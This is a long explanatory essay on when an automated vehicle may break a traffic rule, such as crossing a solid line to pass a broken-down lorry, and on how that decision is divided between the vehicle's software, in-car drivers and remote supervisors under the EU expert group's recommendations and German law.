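# Asking a human to decide when an automated vehicle should break a traffic rule: time, information and responsibility

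## When an automated vehicle may have to break a traffic rule

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Developers normally program such vehicles to obey the traffic rules, which works on most trips. Occasionally, though, obeying a rule is impossible, dangerous or pointless, and someone has to decide whether the vehicle should break it. This choice is called the *non-compliance decision*. One option is to ask a person, who may be in the driving seat or at a desk many kilometres away.

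Suppose a lorry has broken down on a street with one lane each way, a solid centre line and a speed limit of 50 km/h. It blocks the lane and is visible from 80 m. To get past it, a vehicle has to cross the line and cover 30 m in the oncoming lane. Most human drivers would slow down, look for oncoming traffic, wait for a gap if necessary, and go round.

Whether crossing a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle breaks a rule depends on the country. In Britain, rule 129 of the Highway Code (*General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*) allows it if it is necessary and the road is clear. The German road traffic regulations forbid crossing a solid line, even with part of the vehicle. The lorry example assumes a rule like the German one.

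Solid double lines tend to mark places with a poor view ahead, mostly because of bends, according to the British driving test agency's explanation on Driving Theory 4 All. A careful driver who crosses the line therefore checks for the danger it is there to prevent. But the poor view may also keep her from checking, since she may see the lorry from 80 m away without seeing what is coming from behind it.

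Human drivers have considerable room for this sort of judgement. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, point to legal phrases such as "due care" and "reasonable consideration", which assume that the driver has discretion. Police and prosecutors have discretion too, and they never hear of most small breaches. But an automated vehicle records its position, speed and braking, so the authorities could in principle identify every infringement, however slight.

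### Why the vehicle stops and stays there

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, worked through nearly the same case. They start from optimal control, a method in which a controller chooses the steering, braking and throttle inputs with the lowest total cost. For a vehicle that should follow a path and steer smoothly, they write the cost as

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

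Here e(i) is the gap between the desired and predicted paths at moment i, and δ(j) is the steering angle at step j. The designers choose the weights C₁ and C₂. A larger C₁ keeps the vehicle closer to the desired path, and a larger C₂ makes the steering gentler.

Designers can put a traffic rule into this calculation as a *hard constraint*, which rules out every path across the line, or as a *soft constraint*, which allows those paths but adds a penalty. In Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, a car on a two-lane road meets an obstacle and can brake, go left, or go right onto the shoulder. With hard constraints on both lane boundaries, or a very high penalty for crossing them, it brakes to a stop in its lane. That may be the safest result for this one car, but it leaves the car stuck and makes the obstacle longer for the traffic behind. With a low penalty on the left boundary and a firm rule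 against collisions, the car passes when the oncoming lane is free. Where the car could not detect oncoming traffic in time, Gerdes and Thornton would keep the penalty high and consider the shoulder instead.

A common technique is to treat a constraint as absolute until no solution satisfies all the constraints at once, and only then to turn it into a high cost. This helps when a car must either cross the line or hit somebody. It doesn't help when the lorry is blocking the lane, because standing still satisfies every constraint. The vehicle will wait until the lorry moves, unless its designers have also given some weight to completing the journey. They then have to decide how much waiting justifies crossing a painted line.

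It is therefore fairly easy to engineer a vehicle to cross the line. Whether developers may program it to do so is more contentious, and Gerdes seems to have changed his view. In 2016 he and Thornton suggested weighing traffic laws against other goals, including mobility, much as human drivers do. He later co-wrote a stricter proposal, *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which would let a vehicle break an explicit traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision. Even then, there must be no lawful way to avoid the collision, obeying the rule must threaten more harm than breaking it, and the manoeuvre must not breach the duty of care towards another road user.

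Their model is the necessity defence in American law, in which a defendant admits the offence but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. The Florida jury instructions they cite require a harm that is real, imminent and impending. A car stopped behind a lorry faces no such harm. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes accepts breaches such as crossing a double yellow line to avoid a bicycle when there is no oncoming traffic.

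For D'Amato and colleagues, whether an automated vehicle may use the opposite lane to get around a blockage depends on how the legislature worded the rule. If the law forbids driving in the opposite lane except to avoid an obstruction, they would let the vehicle treat a double-parked car as an obstruction and pass it when that is reasonably safe. They would also let a human help to interpret such wording. If the rule has no exception, they would have the vehicle obey it, and a developer who thinks the rule reduces mobility without improving safety should raise that with the regulator. One of their reasons is democratic control, since a change in the traffic code changes what happens on the road if automated vehicles reliably follow it.

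That argument is reasonable, but it may understate the risk of waiting. Reed and colleagues cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suspected that the way automated vehicles stop at intersections contributed. A blocked lane is different from an intersection, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the lorry, but it is evidence against assuming that a stationary vehicle poses no risk.

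### Who is available to decide

Whether an automated vehicle can ask a person for help depends partly on its level of automation. The usual classification, from the engineering organisation SAE International, numbers these levels from 1 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, the driver watches the road throughout and remains responsible for the driving. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when asked. At level 4, the vehicle needs no driver as long as it stays within set limits; the German government, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/25626* (2020), describes this as driverless operation within defined areas. Level 5 removes those limits.

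Vehicles at level 3 and above have an *automated driving system*, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is on. An *in-car driver* sits in the driving seat and either supervises the technology, as at level 2, or must take over when asked, as at level 3. A *takeover request* is the signal that the in-car driver must resume driving. A passenger in a robotaxi (a taxi without a driver) is not an in-car driver, and may be asleep or a child.

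When nobody is in the driving seat, the person asked can be a *remote supervisor*, someone outside the vehicle who answers its questions or approves its manoeuvres. Some have other job titles, such as "remote assistance agent". A remote supervisor might look at the camera pictures and approve the vehicle's planned path round the lorry, while the automated driving system still steered and watched for traffic. German law has a formal procedure for such approvals. *Remote driving* is a different job, in which a person steers and brakes the vehicle from a distance.

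Either of them has to allow for *latency*, the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance on the remote screen, or between a command and its arrival at the vehicle. If the picture is half a second old, an oncoming car doing 50 km/h is already about 7 m closer than it looks.

Whoever decides needs *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it, and foreseeing what will happen next. The lorry is easy to perceive, but the person also has to understand that it has broken down and is not the last vehicle in a queue at a red light. They then have to foresee whether anything could come the other way before the automated vehicle is back in its own lane.

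All of this must fit into the *time budget*, the time between the request to a person and the last moment when an answer is still useful. The budget shrinks as the vehicle approaches the lorry. Once the vehicle has stopped, there is usually more time, but it is still limited because other traffic is arriving behind.

If no useful answer comes, the vehicle needs to fall back on a *minimal risk condition*, the safest stop it can reach by itself when it cannot or may not continue. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the German bill on autonomous driving, defines this as the vehicle standing still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. The definition also covers a stop prompted by the "technical supervision", the law's name for the person who oversees the vehicle from outside. Such a stop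 can still carry risk, because on a street with no lay-by or shoulder the safest available place may well be the lane behind the lorry.

### The expert group's three answers

In 2019 the European Commission set up a group of 14 specialists in ethics, law, philosophy and automated driving. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the group's report (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), contains twenty recommendations. Recommendation 4 is based on the premise that traffic rules are a means to road safety, not an end in themselves, so greater safety may sometimes require breaking one. For such cases, it recommends that policymakers and researchers use manufacturers' data to find out when it would be best to change the rule, to let the vehicle break it and explain why, or to let a human decide.

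Changing the rule is the simplest solution when the situation is common and easy to describe. If a legislature copied the British exception for stationary vehicles, the lorry would no longer be a legal problem. Somebody or something would still have to judge whether crossing is necessary and whether the road is clear, and a lorry waiting at a red light is a stationary vehicle too. Reed and colleagues, three of whom had sat on the expert group, add that nobody can write an explicit rule for every situation, because weather, traffic and the behaviour of other road users vary too much. They also consider special traffic rules for automated vehicles the wrong approach.

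The next answer is to let the vehicle break the rule without asking anyone, provided that it can supply an explanation of its choice. The courts then judge whether greater safety justified it. Bonnefon and colleagues were unsure about this, and asked researchers to study how far a non-human system can reasonably be expected to interpret a legal or ethical norm and balance it against another. Reed and colleagues doubt that a vehicle could learn to do this from driving examples alone. Collisions are rare, so no set of examples will cover them all. The vehicle would also learn the behaviour without the principles behind it, so it would be poorly prepared for new situations and unable to justify what it did. Reed and colleagues instead propose "ethical goal functions", in which public authorities, with input from citizens, would define what a vehicle should optimise. The vehicle would then compare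 the risks of obeying and not obeying the rule on that basis.

Bonnefon and colleagues accept that a person may need to be involved when it is unclear how a rule applies or whether breaking it is necessary. This could be the user inside the vehicle, a remote operator, or a worker in a remote centre who authorises the breach. In their view, responsibility should pass to the person only if that person has "sufficient time and information to make responsible control decisions", and people should never receive a task for which humans are unsuited or for which they lack sufficient training.

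The second half of the condition matters because extra seconds don't help with a task that people do badly however long they have, and a better camera doesn't help an operator who has never learned what it fails to show. Gerdes and Thornton similarly asked whether a driver who has been busy with something else, and gets control back through an emergency switch, can regain awareness quickly enough to make the decision and then steer and brake safely. Bonnefon and colleagues also want a record of every such transfer, kept in a way that respects privacy, so that others can examine the decision afterwards.

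Recommendation 4 says that the pursuit of comfort or efficiency does not justify a breach. The group's example of an acceptable breach is a vehicle that mounts a kerb to let an emergency vehicle through. The lorry is a harder case. If the only thing at stake is that the passenger will be late, the vehicle should wait, and on a literal reading this applies even on an empty street with a perfect view. If cars are stopping behind it just after a bend, or there is an ambulance in the queue, safety gives a reason to move. Passing the same lorry can therefore be unjustified at one moment and justified five minutes later, so the person who decides needs to know whether there is a safety reason at that moment. Most human drivers would probably find the exclusion of comfort and efficiency far too strict, and Gerdes and Thornton's weighing of mobility is closer to how people drive.

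Bonnefon and colleagues do not specify how many seconds the person needs or what they must see. Elsewhere in the report they ask that a handover leave the user enough time to regain situation awareness, and they call sudden requests unsafe. Their evidence is a few simulator studies. In one, drivers had two seconds to react to a sudden failure just before a curve, and none of them kept the car on the road. In others, professional lorry drivers coped well with timely requests in non-critical situations. These studies tested how drivers take back control of the vehicle. They did not test drivers who also had to decide whether breaking a rule was justified, or who were watching the road remotely through a camera. It remains unclear how much time and information is sufficient, for whom and in which situation.

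## Which cases should go to a person, and to whom

The broken-down lorry is a fairly good case to hand to a person, because the vehicle can stop before anyone has to decide. Other cases are less suitable, and a few shouldn't go to a person at all. The European expert group did not say which of its three answers fits which case.

### Four questions for sorting the cases

Four questions are enough to sort most cases:

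1. Can the vehicle stop safely and wait? If not, the software has to decide, because a person's answer would probably come too late.
2. Is the doubt one that a person can resolve better than the system? If not, asking only adds delay and another chance of error.
3. What harm follows from a wrong yes, and what harm from a wrong no? The comparison determines how sure the person has to be, and what the vehicle should do if nobody answers.
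4. Is the case common enough for somebody to write it into the rules or the software? If so, people should handle it only until that has happened.

A vehicle can't always wait safely for advice. It can't stay on a level crossing, for example, and even an ordinary stop can be risky. In the debate on the German bill of 2021, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, noted that a vehicle might already be standing in front of an obstacle when the remote supervisor first hears of the problem. Leaving it there could be the only safe choice, but it could also endanger other traffic. The Bundesrat therefore argued that waiting needs the supervisor's approval just as a manoeuvre does, and the government accepted the point.

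People are usually good at working out what is going on, because they can use clues that nobody programmed. For example, a lorry driver sitting on the kerb with a phone suggests that the lorry has broken down. People can also often tell whether a man in a yellow jacket is a police officer. They are often worse at measurement. Radar can measure how fast an oncoming car is approaching, while someone watching a camera picture has to guess. Other questions are about values, such as how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable to save an ambulance ten seconds. A person can answer that, but the next person may answer differently, and it isn't obvious why whoever is on duty should decide.

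None of this helps if the system fails to flag a case as doubtful. A vehicle whose software classifies the lorry as the end of a queue will wait behind it without sending a request to anyone. Reed and colleagues raise a similar problem with handing control to a human so that the vehicle can leave the road, because the system must first detect, promptly and accurately, that it needs the human.

A little arithmetic makes the comparison of harms more precise. Let p be the probability that breaking the rule is right in this situation, Y the harm from a wrong yes, and N the harm from a wrong no. Saying yes has an expected harm of (1 − p)Y, and saying no has an expected harm of pN. Yes is the better answer only if

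p > Y / (Y + N)

If the harm from a wrong yes (Y) is 99 times the harm from a wrong no (N), the person must be more than 99% sure that yes is right before choosing it. The expert group excludes comfort and efficiency, so N can include only harm to safety. If waiting endangers nobody, N is zero, and even complete certainty doesn't justify a yes. Nobody at the roadside will have real figures for Y and N, so the formula is mostly useful beforehand, for choosing what the vehicle does by default.

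A person who approves the same manoeuvre forty times a day is doing work that a rule could do. Those approvals are still useful for a while, because they give a legislature or a developer examples to base the rule on. Some common cases will be hard to write a rule for because they look different every time.

### Six cases

At 50 km/h, gentle braking at 3 m/s² stops the vehicle in about 32 m, so it can easily stop behind a lorry visible from 80 m. A person can then say whether the lorry has broken down. To pass the lorry, the vehicle also needs a gap in the oncoming traffic. If it pulls out from a standstill and accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it takes a little over six seconds to cover the 30 m in the oncoming lane. A car coming the other way at 50 km/h travels almost 90 m in that time, so nearly 120 m of road ahead must be clear when the vehicle sets off. If the lorry or a bend hides part of that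 stretch, the vehicle should not pull out, whether a person or the vehicle decides. D'Amato and colleagues warn that a court may consider a lane change into an area that is out of sight negligent rather than necessary, because the likely harm is unknown.

The lorry case should therefore go to a person, who supplies the facts while the sensors check the gap. In a nearly identical example from the explanatory notes to the German bill, which the Bundesrat quotes, the remote supervisor approves passing a crashed vehicle by using the oncoming lane. But delivery vans block lanes every day, so in the long run the traffic rules themselves should permit passing, and the person would only need to recognise unusual obstacles.

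At a red light that never changes, the vehicle is already stopped, and the question is whether the light is faulty or just slow. The automated driving system can time the light. A person can notice that every other approach has had a green light three times, or can ring the road authority. Wrongly refusing permission to cross mainly causes delay, plus some risk if drivers behind start to pull round, but wrongly giving it could put the vehicle in front of drivers who have a green light and no reason to slow down. So the person should first look for a lawful way out, such as another route, and approve the breach only with good evidence of a fault and a clear view of the crossing traffic. Developers can fix in advance how long the vehicle waits before it sends a request, but they will find it harder to list every way a junction can fail.

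Whether a vehicle should mount the kerb to let an ambulance pass is harder to decide. The expert group gave this as an example of an acceptable breach, but under the Highway Code, British drivers should avoid it. The Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive on a footpath, with a defence for saving life, putting out a fire or a similar emergency. There is very little case law on what that defence covers.

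Reed and colleagues studied the responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales. The 178 respondents included manufacturers, police forces, charities and private individuals. A majority accepted mounting the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. Only a small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. A minority would never allow it, because children and people with disabilities may be unable to get out of the way.

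In this case the vehicle can stop but the ambulance can't wait, so the time budget is short. It makes sense for the software to pull over, stop and leave a gap first. If the ambulance is still stuck, a person can check whether the pavement is empty and whether another driver could make room more easily, and the vehicle can then mount the kerb at walking pace. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the British industry body, preferred redesigning the road over extending automated driving onto pavements. It would accept kerb-mounting as a last resort until vehicles routinely receive a radio warning that an emergency vehicle is coming. Such a warning would also lengthen the time budget.

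Software should clearly make the decision to exceed the speed limit to escape a hazard. For example, an overtaking vehicle may meet an oncoming car and need to speed to get back into its lane in time. Some respondents to the Law Commission would have capped such speeding at five or ten seconds, which would be over before a remote supervisor had worked out what was on the screen. Opponents replied that a driver should never begin a manoeuvre that needs excessive speed, or should abandon it. This is mostly right for an automated vehicle, which can calculate the whole manoeuvre before pulling out, but it doesn't cover a hazard that someone else creates halfway through. The respondents who would allow speeding for safety agreed that a request from the vehicle's user is not a sufficient reason to speed.

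A vehicle that a police officer waves through a red light often breaks no rule. Dutch law ranks an officer's instructions above traffic lights, signs and general rules. The Bundesrat wanted the German bill to mention police signals and the blue lights of emergency vehicles explicitly, but the government refused because the existing traffic rules, which the vehicle had to follow, already covered both. Asking a person to "approve a violation" would therefore confuse them. It is more useful to ask whether the figure in the junction is a police officer and is waving at this vehicle. If the figure is a passer-by trying to help, the red light still applies. People read gestures well, so this is a good case to send to a person until software can read them reliably.

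A school bus stopped with its signals on is, like the lorry, a large stationary vehicle that blocks the way and seems easy to go round. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for it because children may be crossing. Waiting is safe and usually short. Wrongly allowing the vehicle to pass could kill a child, while wrongly refusing would delay it by perhaps a minute. If the first harm is ten thousand times as bad as the second, the person has to be more than 99.99% sure that passing is right, and a glance at a camera picture can't make them that sure. The case is also common and easy to describe, so the software should keep the vehicle stopped, and nobody should be able to override it. State laws differ on whether traffic on the far side of a divided road must stop too, but developers can put that into the map. A bus that has broken down with its signals on is an exception, and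 the vehicle can wait while somebody speaks to the bus driver or calls the police.

### The driver in the car or the supervisor at a distance

Four of the six cases leave something for a person to do. Whether that person should be the in-car driver or the remote supervisor depends on what the case requires.

Because the in-car driver is at the scene, she can hear a siren before the ambulance is in view, lower the window and ask the lorry driver what has happened, or catch the police officer's eye. She feels how steep the road is, and she will be in the collision if she gets it wrong. A remote supervisor depends on cameras and perhaps microphones, and sees the scene with a slight delay. But good equipment can give the supervisor information the driver lacks, such as a view from the roof, a recording of the last two minutes, or reports from other vehicles that have passed the same junction.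 The driver is probably better placed to decide in the cases of the officer and the ambulance, though the supervisor may well be better placed for the broken traffic light.

Neither the driver nor the supervisor is reliably alert. A level 3 driver may have been reading and needs time to understand the street after looking up. The supervisor is at work and expects requests, but the previous one may have concerned a different vehicle in another part of the city. The Bundesrat worried that supervisors might react late or wrongly because they are intoxicated or not paying attention, though colleagues in a control room might notice.

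Knowledge of local rules is a reason to send a case to the supervisor, provided that the operator has trained her for the place. The in-car driver may have a licence but be on holiday and not know whether she may cross a solid line there. But a supervisor who covers cities in several states has the same difficulty many times a day, so she needs to see the local rule on the screen.

Availability also matters. The in-car driver is always within reach, but no one can replace her if she is ill or asleep. A remote centre can pass a difficult case to someone more experienced, but it can also have a queue or lose its connection to the vehicle. A storm that knocks out traffic lights across a city would produce hundreds of requests at once.

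Their motives also differ. The in-car driver wants to get home, and the supervisor works for a company that wants the fleet to keep moving. Both have a reason unrelated to safety to approve breaking the rule, and both might tell themselves it is about safety. This is another argument for deciding on the default in advance.

If an attentive driver is in the car, she should get the cases that depend on gestures, sounds or quick local judgement. The supervisor should get the cases in which the vehicle has already stopped and a few more seconds would improve the answer. In a robotaxi, the supervisor gets all of these cases, including those a driver in the car would handle better.

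Sometimes neither the driver nor a remote operator is suitable. There may be too little time, as with the oncoming car, or the lorry may hide the same stretch of road from both the driver and the cameras. The driver may be unfit while the connection to the operator is down. The disagreement may also be about values, such as how much risk to pedestrians is justified to save an ambulance a few seconds, and a legislature is better placed to settle that than a driver or an operator. In an emergency, the vehicle has to act on principles that somebody wrote earlier. When there is no emergency, it should stay in, or move to, a minimal risk condition.

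### Letting the vehicle weigh the rules

Reed and colleagues would rather have the vehicle decide. They examined speeding and mounting the pavement to find out whether rules alone could govern an automated vehicle, and concluded from the disagreement among respondents that rules alone were not enough. They propose an ethical goal function instead, which the vehicle would use to score each possible action and choose the highest-scoring one. For a decision about speed, the inputs might include the collision risk, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users.

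Reed and colleagues base the function on "augmented utilitarianism", a framework that considers the final outcome but can also give weight to who acts, what kind of action it is, and how those affected perceive it as the event unfolds. They suggest a common international framework, perhaps under the United Nations forum on road traffic safety, with each country setting its own values. Governments would test the function in simulations and revise it with experience, but individual users could not change it. They also reject the "ethical knob", a proposed control that would let occupants choose in advance whether the vehicle favours them, other people or neither.

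This would move many non-compliance decisions from the person at the roadside to legislators, who have more time and are answerable to voters. That is an improvement for questions of value, but it helps much less with questions of fact. To compare waiting with passing, the vehicle needs a probability that the lorry has broken down. If its sensors can't supply a good one, the score will be wrong even if the function was chosen democratically. A remote supervisor could still help by telling the vehicle whether the lorry has broken down.

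When the function should apply is also unresolved. If it governs only exceptional situations, somebody has to define "exceptional", which Reed and colleagues acknowledge is as hard as writing the exceptions into the rules. If it runs all the time, the vehicle may calculate whether to stop at every empty red light, and legislators would have to decide how much value to place on obeying the rules for its own sake.

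A first attempt to find out what the public wants shows that such a function is still far off. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,502 responses to a British online survey about a self-driving bus and held two workshops with fifteen people in total. Respondents rated statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). They gave a mean score of 7.68 to the statement that the bus should not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic, for example by crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist. They gave a mean of 7.32 to the statement that it should break them to avoid a collision, for example by swerving across the same lines to miss a pedestrian. These answers are close to the expert group's distinction between safety and efficiency, so the exclusion that seems too strict for human drivers may be popular for driverless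 buses.

People were again divided over emergency vehicles. Survey respondents tended to favour breaking a rule to let one pass, but when the second workshop considered a bus that would have to move into a crossing on red for an ambulance, most participants put legality first. One participant said the bus should not break the law, and then thought of a traffic light stuck on red. The researchers had recruited mostly through Facebook, so the figures don't represent the British public. To estimate priorities, they also had to decide which statements counted for or against each of eight factors, including legality, fairness and cost. These decisions are also human judgements, made very early by people who will never see the junction. The 2023 study by Reed and colleagues produced some broad limits, such as taking no risks to save time, and proposed simulation studies to find the actual parameters.

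D'Amato and colleagues need no new function, because they think existing law already contains the answers. They translate its principles into three boundaries around the vehicle, which the planning software checks roughly ten seconds ahead. Other road users inside the outermost boundary, the ride comfort envelope, may force the vehicle to brake uncomfortably. The duty of care envelope marks the smallest distance that still respects the vehicle's legal duty to others. The collision envelope lies at the bodywork, or slightly outside it to allow for sensor error.

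The planner treats a collision as imminent when it predicts that someone or something will enter the collision envelope. If the vehicle can prevent the collision only by breaking a traffic rule, it may do so only if it brings nobody new inside its duty of care envelope and its planned path ends in lawful driving or a minimal risk condition. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the vehicle swerves across the line. If a car is coming, the vehicle stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even if it will still hit the pedestrian.

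In emergencies this does mean that no person decides on the spot, and rightly, since nobody could answer in time. The engineers who set the size of the envelopes make the judgement beforehand. D'Amato and colleagues admit that a duty of care envelope that is too large can rule out an evasive move that would have worked. The engineers also have to guess how courts will read the law. A Texas court held that a driver may leave her lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist, while a Florida court upheld a traffic stop because a car stood more than twelve inches from the kerb. D'Amato and colleagues also allow human help with loosely worded rules, and only that help could still come during the journey.

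Traffic law is hard to code even where it looks precise. Under Dutch law, drivers must keep right "as much as possible" and stop at a yellow light unless the distance is too short to do so reasonably. Henry Prakken examined this law in 2017, and D'Amato and colleagues summarise his findings. Where rules conflict, a programmer needs an explicit order of priority. Questions of liability are harder because they depend on what is reasonable, and Prakken suggested that industry standards could define this more precisely for automated vehicles. A standards committee would then make some of these judgements in advance.

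He also argued that law outside the traffic code resolves many apparent conflicts. His example is case law that accepts running a red light to take an injured person to hospital. D'Amato and colleagues cite a Californian judge who similarly wrote that nobody should have to bleed to death for the sake of the speed law. Even with such an exception in its software, a vehicle might be unable to tell whether a passenger is badly hurt or only drunk. A remote supervisor can talk to the passenger, and can also call an ambulance, which may make the breach unnecessary.

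People still have work to do after traffic rules have been successfully translated into code. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a system by the researcher Bhuiyan that puts the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, into formal logic and determines whether overtaking is safe. Bhuiyan tested it on simulated overtaking scenarios and had experts in the field interpret the results. They had time to do this because no vehicle was yet using the rules on a road. But the system also needed a description of the surroundings to reach a conclusion. If the sensors can't distinguish a broken-down lorry from one waiting in a queue, that description is unreliable and a person still has to check.

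## Dividing the decision between the vehicle and the person

A remote supervisor who only tells the vehicle that the lorry has broken down has a much smaller job than one who steers the vehicle round it. Other arrangements fall between these two, and each leaves the person with a different part of the decision whether to break the rule. A person who is asked to do less generally needs less time and information.

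### Four forms of request

The smallest request is a factual question, such as whether the lorry has broken down. The person answers it, and the vehicle does everything else, including deciding whether to cross the line. She needs a clear view of the lorry and perhaps a recording of the last minute, but she doesn't need to see the oncoming lane. If the hazard lights are flashing and the driver is sitting on the kerb, she can answer in a few seconds, and her answer remains useful until the lorry moves.

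The drawback is that the developers, rather than she, really made the non-compliance decision when they programmed the vehicle to cross a solid line to pass any lorry that a person reports as broken down. She may not realise that answering yes sends a vehicle into the oncoming lane. A factual question works better when the answer shows that the vehicle wouldn't be breaking a rule, for example when the person waving at a red light is a police officer.

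Approving a manoeuvre requires more of the person. The vehicle shows its planned path round the lorry, and she decides whether breaking the rule is justified. The vehicle still steers, brakes and watches for traffic. She now has to know which rule the path would break and where the path ends, and check along it for things the software may have misread, such as a loose cable or wet concrete. She is also likely to consider only the options the vehicle shows her. If the screen shows one path, to the left of the lorry, she may not think of the side street 20 m back.

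If the vehicle has no usable manoeuvre to propose, it can ask the person to specify one, for example by marking points on a map or telling it to reverse to a side street. The vehicle checks the instruction and carries it out. Devising a manoeuvre normally takes longer than checking one. The person also needs to know how wide the vehicle is, how tightly it turns, what is behind it, and which manoeuvres its software can perform.

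The most demanding request is for the person to drive. She controls steering and speed from moment to moment, and the vehicle keeps little more than emergency braking. She needs a view in every direction, and a remote driver also needs very low latency. Unless she stops before crossing the line, she can't spend half a minute considering whether crossing it is justified, and has to decide while watching the oncoming traffic.

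In Germany, this last request is the only one the law provides for an in-car driver. Under §§ 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), last amended in May 2026, the system in a car with a driver must be able to obey the traffic rules, detect when the driver has to take over, and signal this with a "sufficient time reserve". The driver must then take over without delay. The law has no procedure for the car to keep driving while the driver approves a path across the line.

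For vehicles without a driver, the Act uses the two middle forms, approving and specifying. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) sums up the approach as "No remote driving" and adds that the supervisor is not a substitute for the driver. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) compares the arrangement to a remote control with a kill switch. The comparison is only half right, because the supervisor can switch the system off but can't steer or brake. The ministry drafted separate rules for remote driving, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024), and German law treats a person who steers from a distance as the vehicle's driver.

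### The German approval procedure

If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must first stop in a minimal risk condition (§ 1e(2) no. 3). This applies to trivial breaches, such as crossing a painted line, as much as to running a red light.

The vehicle must then propose manoeuvres for continuing the journey and send the remote supervisor data for judging the situation (no. 4). It must also signal that it needs her approval (no. 9), and here the Act again mentions a sufficient time reserve.

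Once the vehicle has signalled a manoeuvre, the supervisor must assess it, and must release it if the data allow her to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety (§ 1f(2) no. 1). The government's bill of March 2021 contained neither the word "assess" nor the condition about road safety. Read literally, it obliged her to release a manoeuvre once the data let her judge it, even if she judged it to be dangerous. The government probably didn't intend this, since it wrote in the bill's explanatory notes that she was expected to assess the manoeuvre. The wording now in force removes the problem.

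When the conditions hold, the supervisor has a duty to release the manoeuvre. She doesn't need a safety reason for breaking the rule, although she would under the European expert group's Recommendation 4. This makes her task easier, because she judges the risk of passing without having to compare it with the risk of waiting. This also means a company can break traffic rules just to save time, as long as safety doesn't suffer.

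After the supervisor has decided, the vehicle runs its own check. If she has specified a manoeuvre that would endanger people in traffic or bystanders, the vehicle must not carry it out and must return to a minimal risk condition (§ 1e(2) no. 5). Read literally, this rule covers only manoeuvres that she specifies. In their legal commentary *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, Kleemann and Arzt (2021) assume that the vehicle must also recheck its own proposals after she approves them. This is the better reading because the traffic may have changed since the vehicle made the proposal.

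A separate provision, § 1e(3), deals with "other impairments" that the vehicle can't resolve alone. In these cases it is enough if the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre and the vehicle can carry it out by itself. The explanatory notes give an example almost identical to the lorry case, a stationary obstacle on a two-lane road with a solid line. The government expected that automated driving systems would not handle every such situation at first.

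The notes assume that the vehicle will normally be standing safely by the time it needs this help. Their two further examples are a traffic light stuck on red and a slow drive to the nearest lay-by so that passengers can get out. The notes exclude sudden disturbances that need an immediate response, which the vehicle must handle alone.

### What "sufficient" leaves open

Neither § 1e nor the explanatory notes give a figure for the "sufficient time reserve", and it isn't clear which requests need one. In no. 9 the phrase follows the word for deactivation, so grammatically it may apply only when the supervisor has to switch the system off. The notes also apply it to approval requests, so that the supervisor can carry out her duties. Since her duty is to assess the manoeuvre, this only means that she must have enough time to assess it. In § 1e(3) the phrase clearly covers requests to specify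 a manoeuvre.

It is also uncertain when the reserve runs out. Suppose the vehicle sends its request as soon as the lorry comes into view at 80 m, continues at 50 km/h, and then brakes gently to stop 10 m short of the lorry. The supervisor has about seven seconds before the vehicle stops. A developer could say that the reserve is those seven seconds, or that it has no limit because a stationary vehicle can wait. The second answer is more sensible for the lorry, but it assumes that waiting is safe.

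The standard for information is no more precise. The data must allow the supervisor to judge the situation, and in practice she has to notice whether they do. She can withhold her approval if the picture is too dark or keeps freezing, but this safeguard doesn't help when a clear picture leaves out a cyclist, because she may not notice that anything is missing.

"Endanger road safety" also needs interpretation, because driving in the oncoming lane always adds some risk. If any extra risk counted, the supervisor could never approve passing a crashed vehicle, which is the government's own example. Some added risk must therefore be acceptable, but § 1f doesn't specify how much, and two conscientious supervisors could easily disagree about whether the same gap between a lorry and a bend is acceptable.

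Kleemann and Arzt doubt whether the procedure is realistic if a vehicle has to stop, make a proposal and check it again at every obstacle behind a solid line. They also object to the requirement in the explanatory notes that the supervisor be ready "at any time". Under the same notes, she need not watch constantly and may look after several vehicles, as long as she can still perform her duties for each. It is unclear how ready she can be for one vehicle while she is dealing with another.

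Operators need a permit for the area in which they run their vehicles. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that supplements the Act, requires applicants to prove that manoeuvres can be approved there at all times. This requirement is useful for staffing and radio coverage, but an approval can still come late if three vehicles send requests at once.

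### Permission to cross and the moment to go

The German procedure suits the lorry well in one respect, because the supervisor can permit the vehicle to cross the line at this place and the vehicle can choose when to go. *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, by the consultancy Rödl & Partner, describes the same division, in which the vehicle plans and carries out all steering and speed control and the supervisor only authorises the plan.

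This works because the two judgements go out of date at different speeds. If the lorry has broken down, it will probably still be there in a minute, and the reasons for and against crossing the line will be much the same. But traffic in the oncoming lane can change in a second or two.

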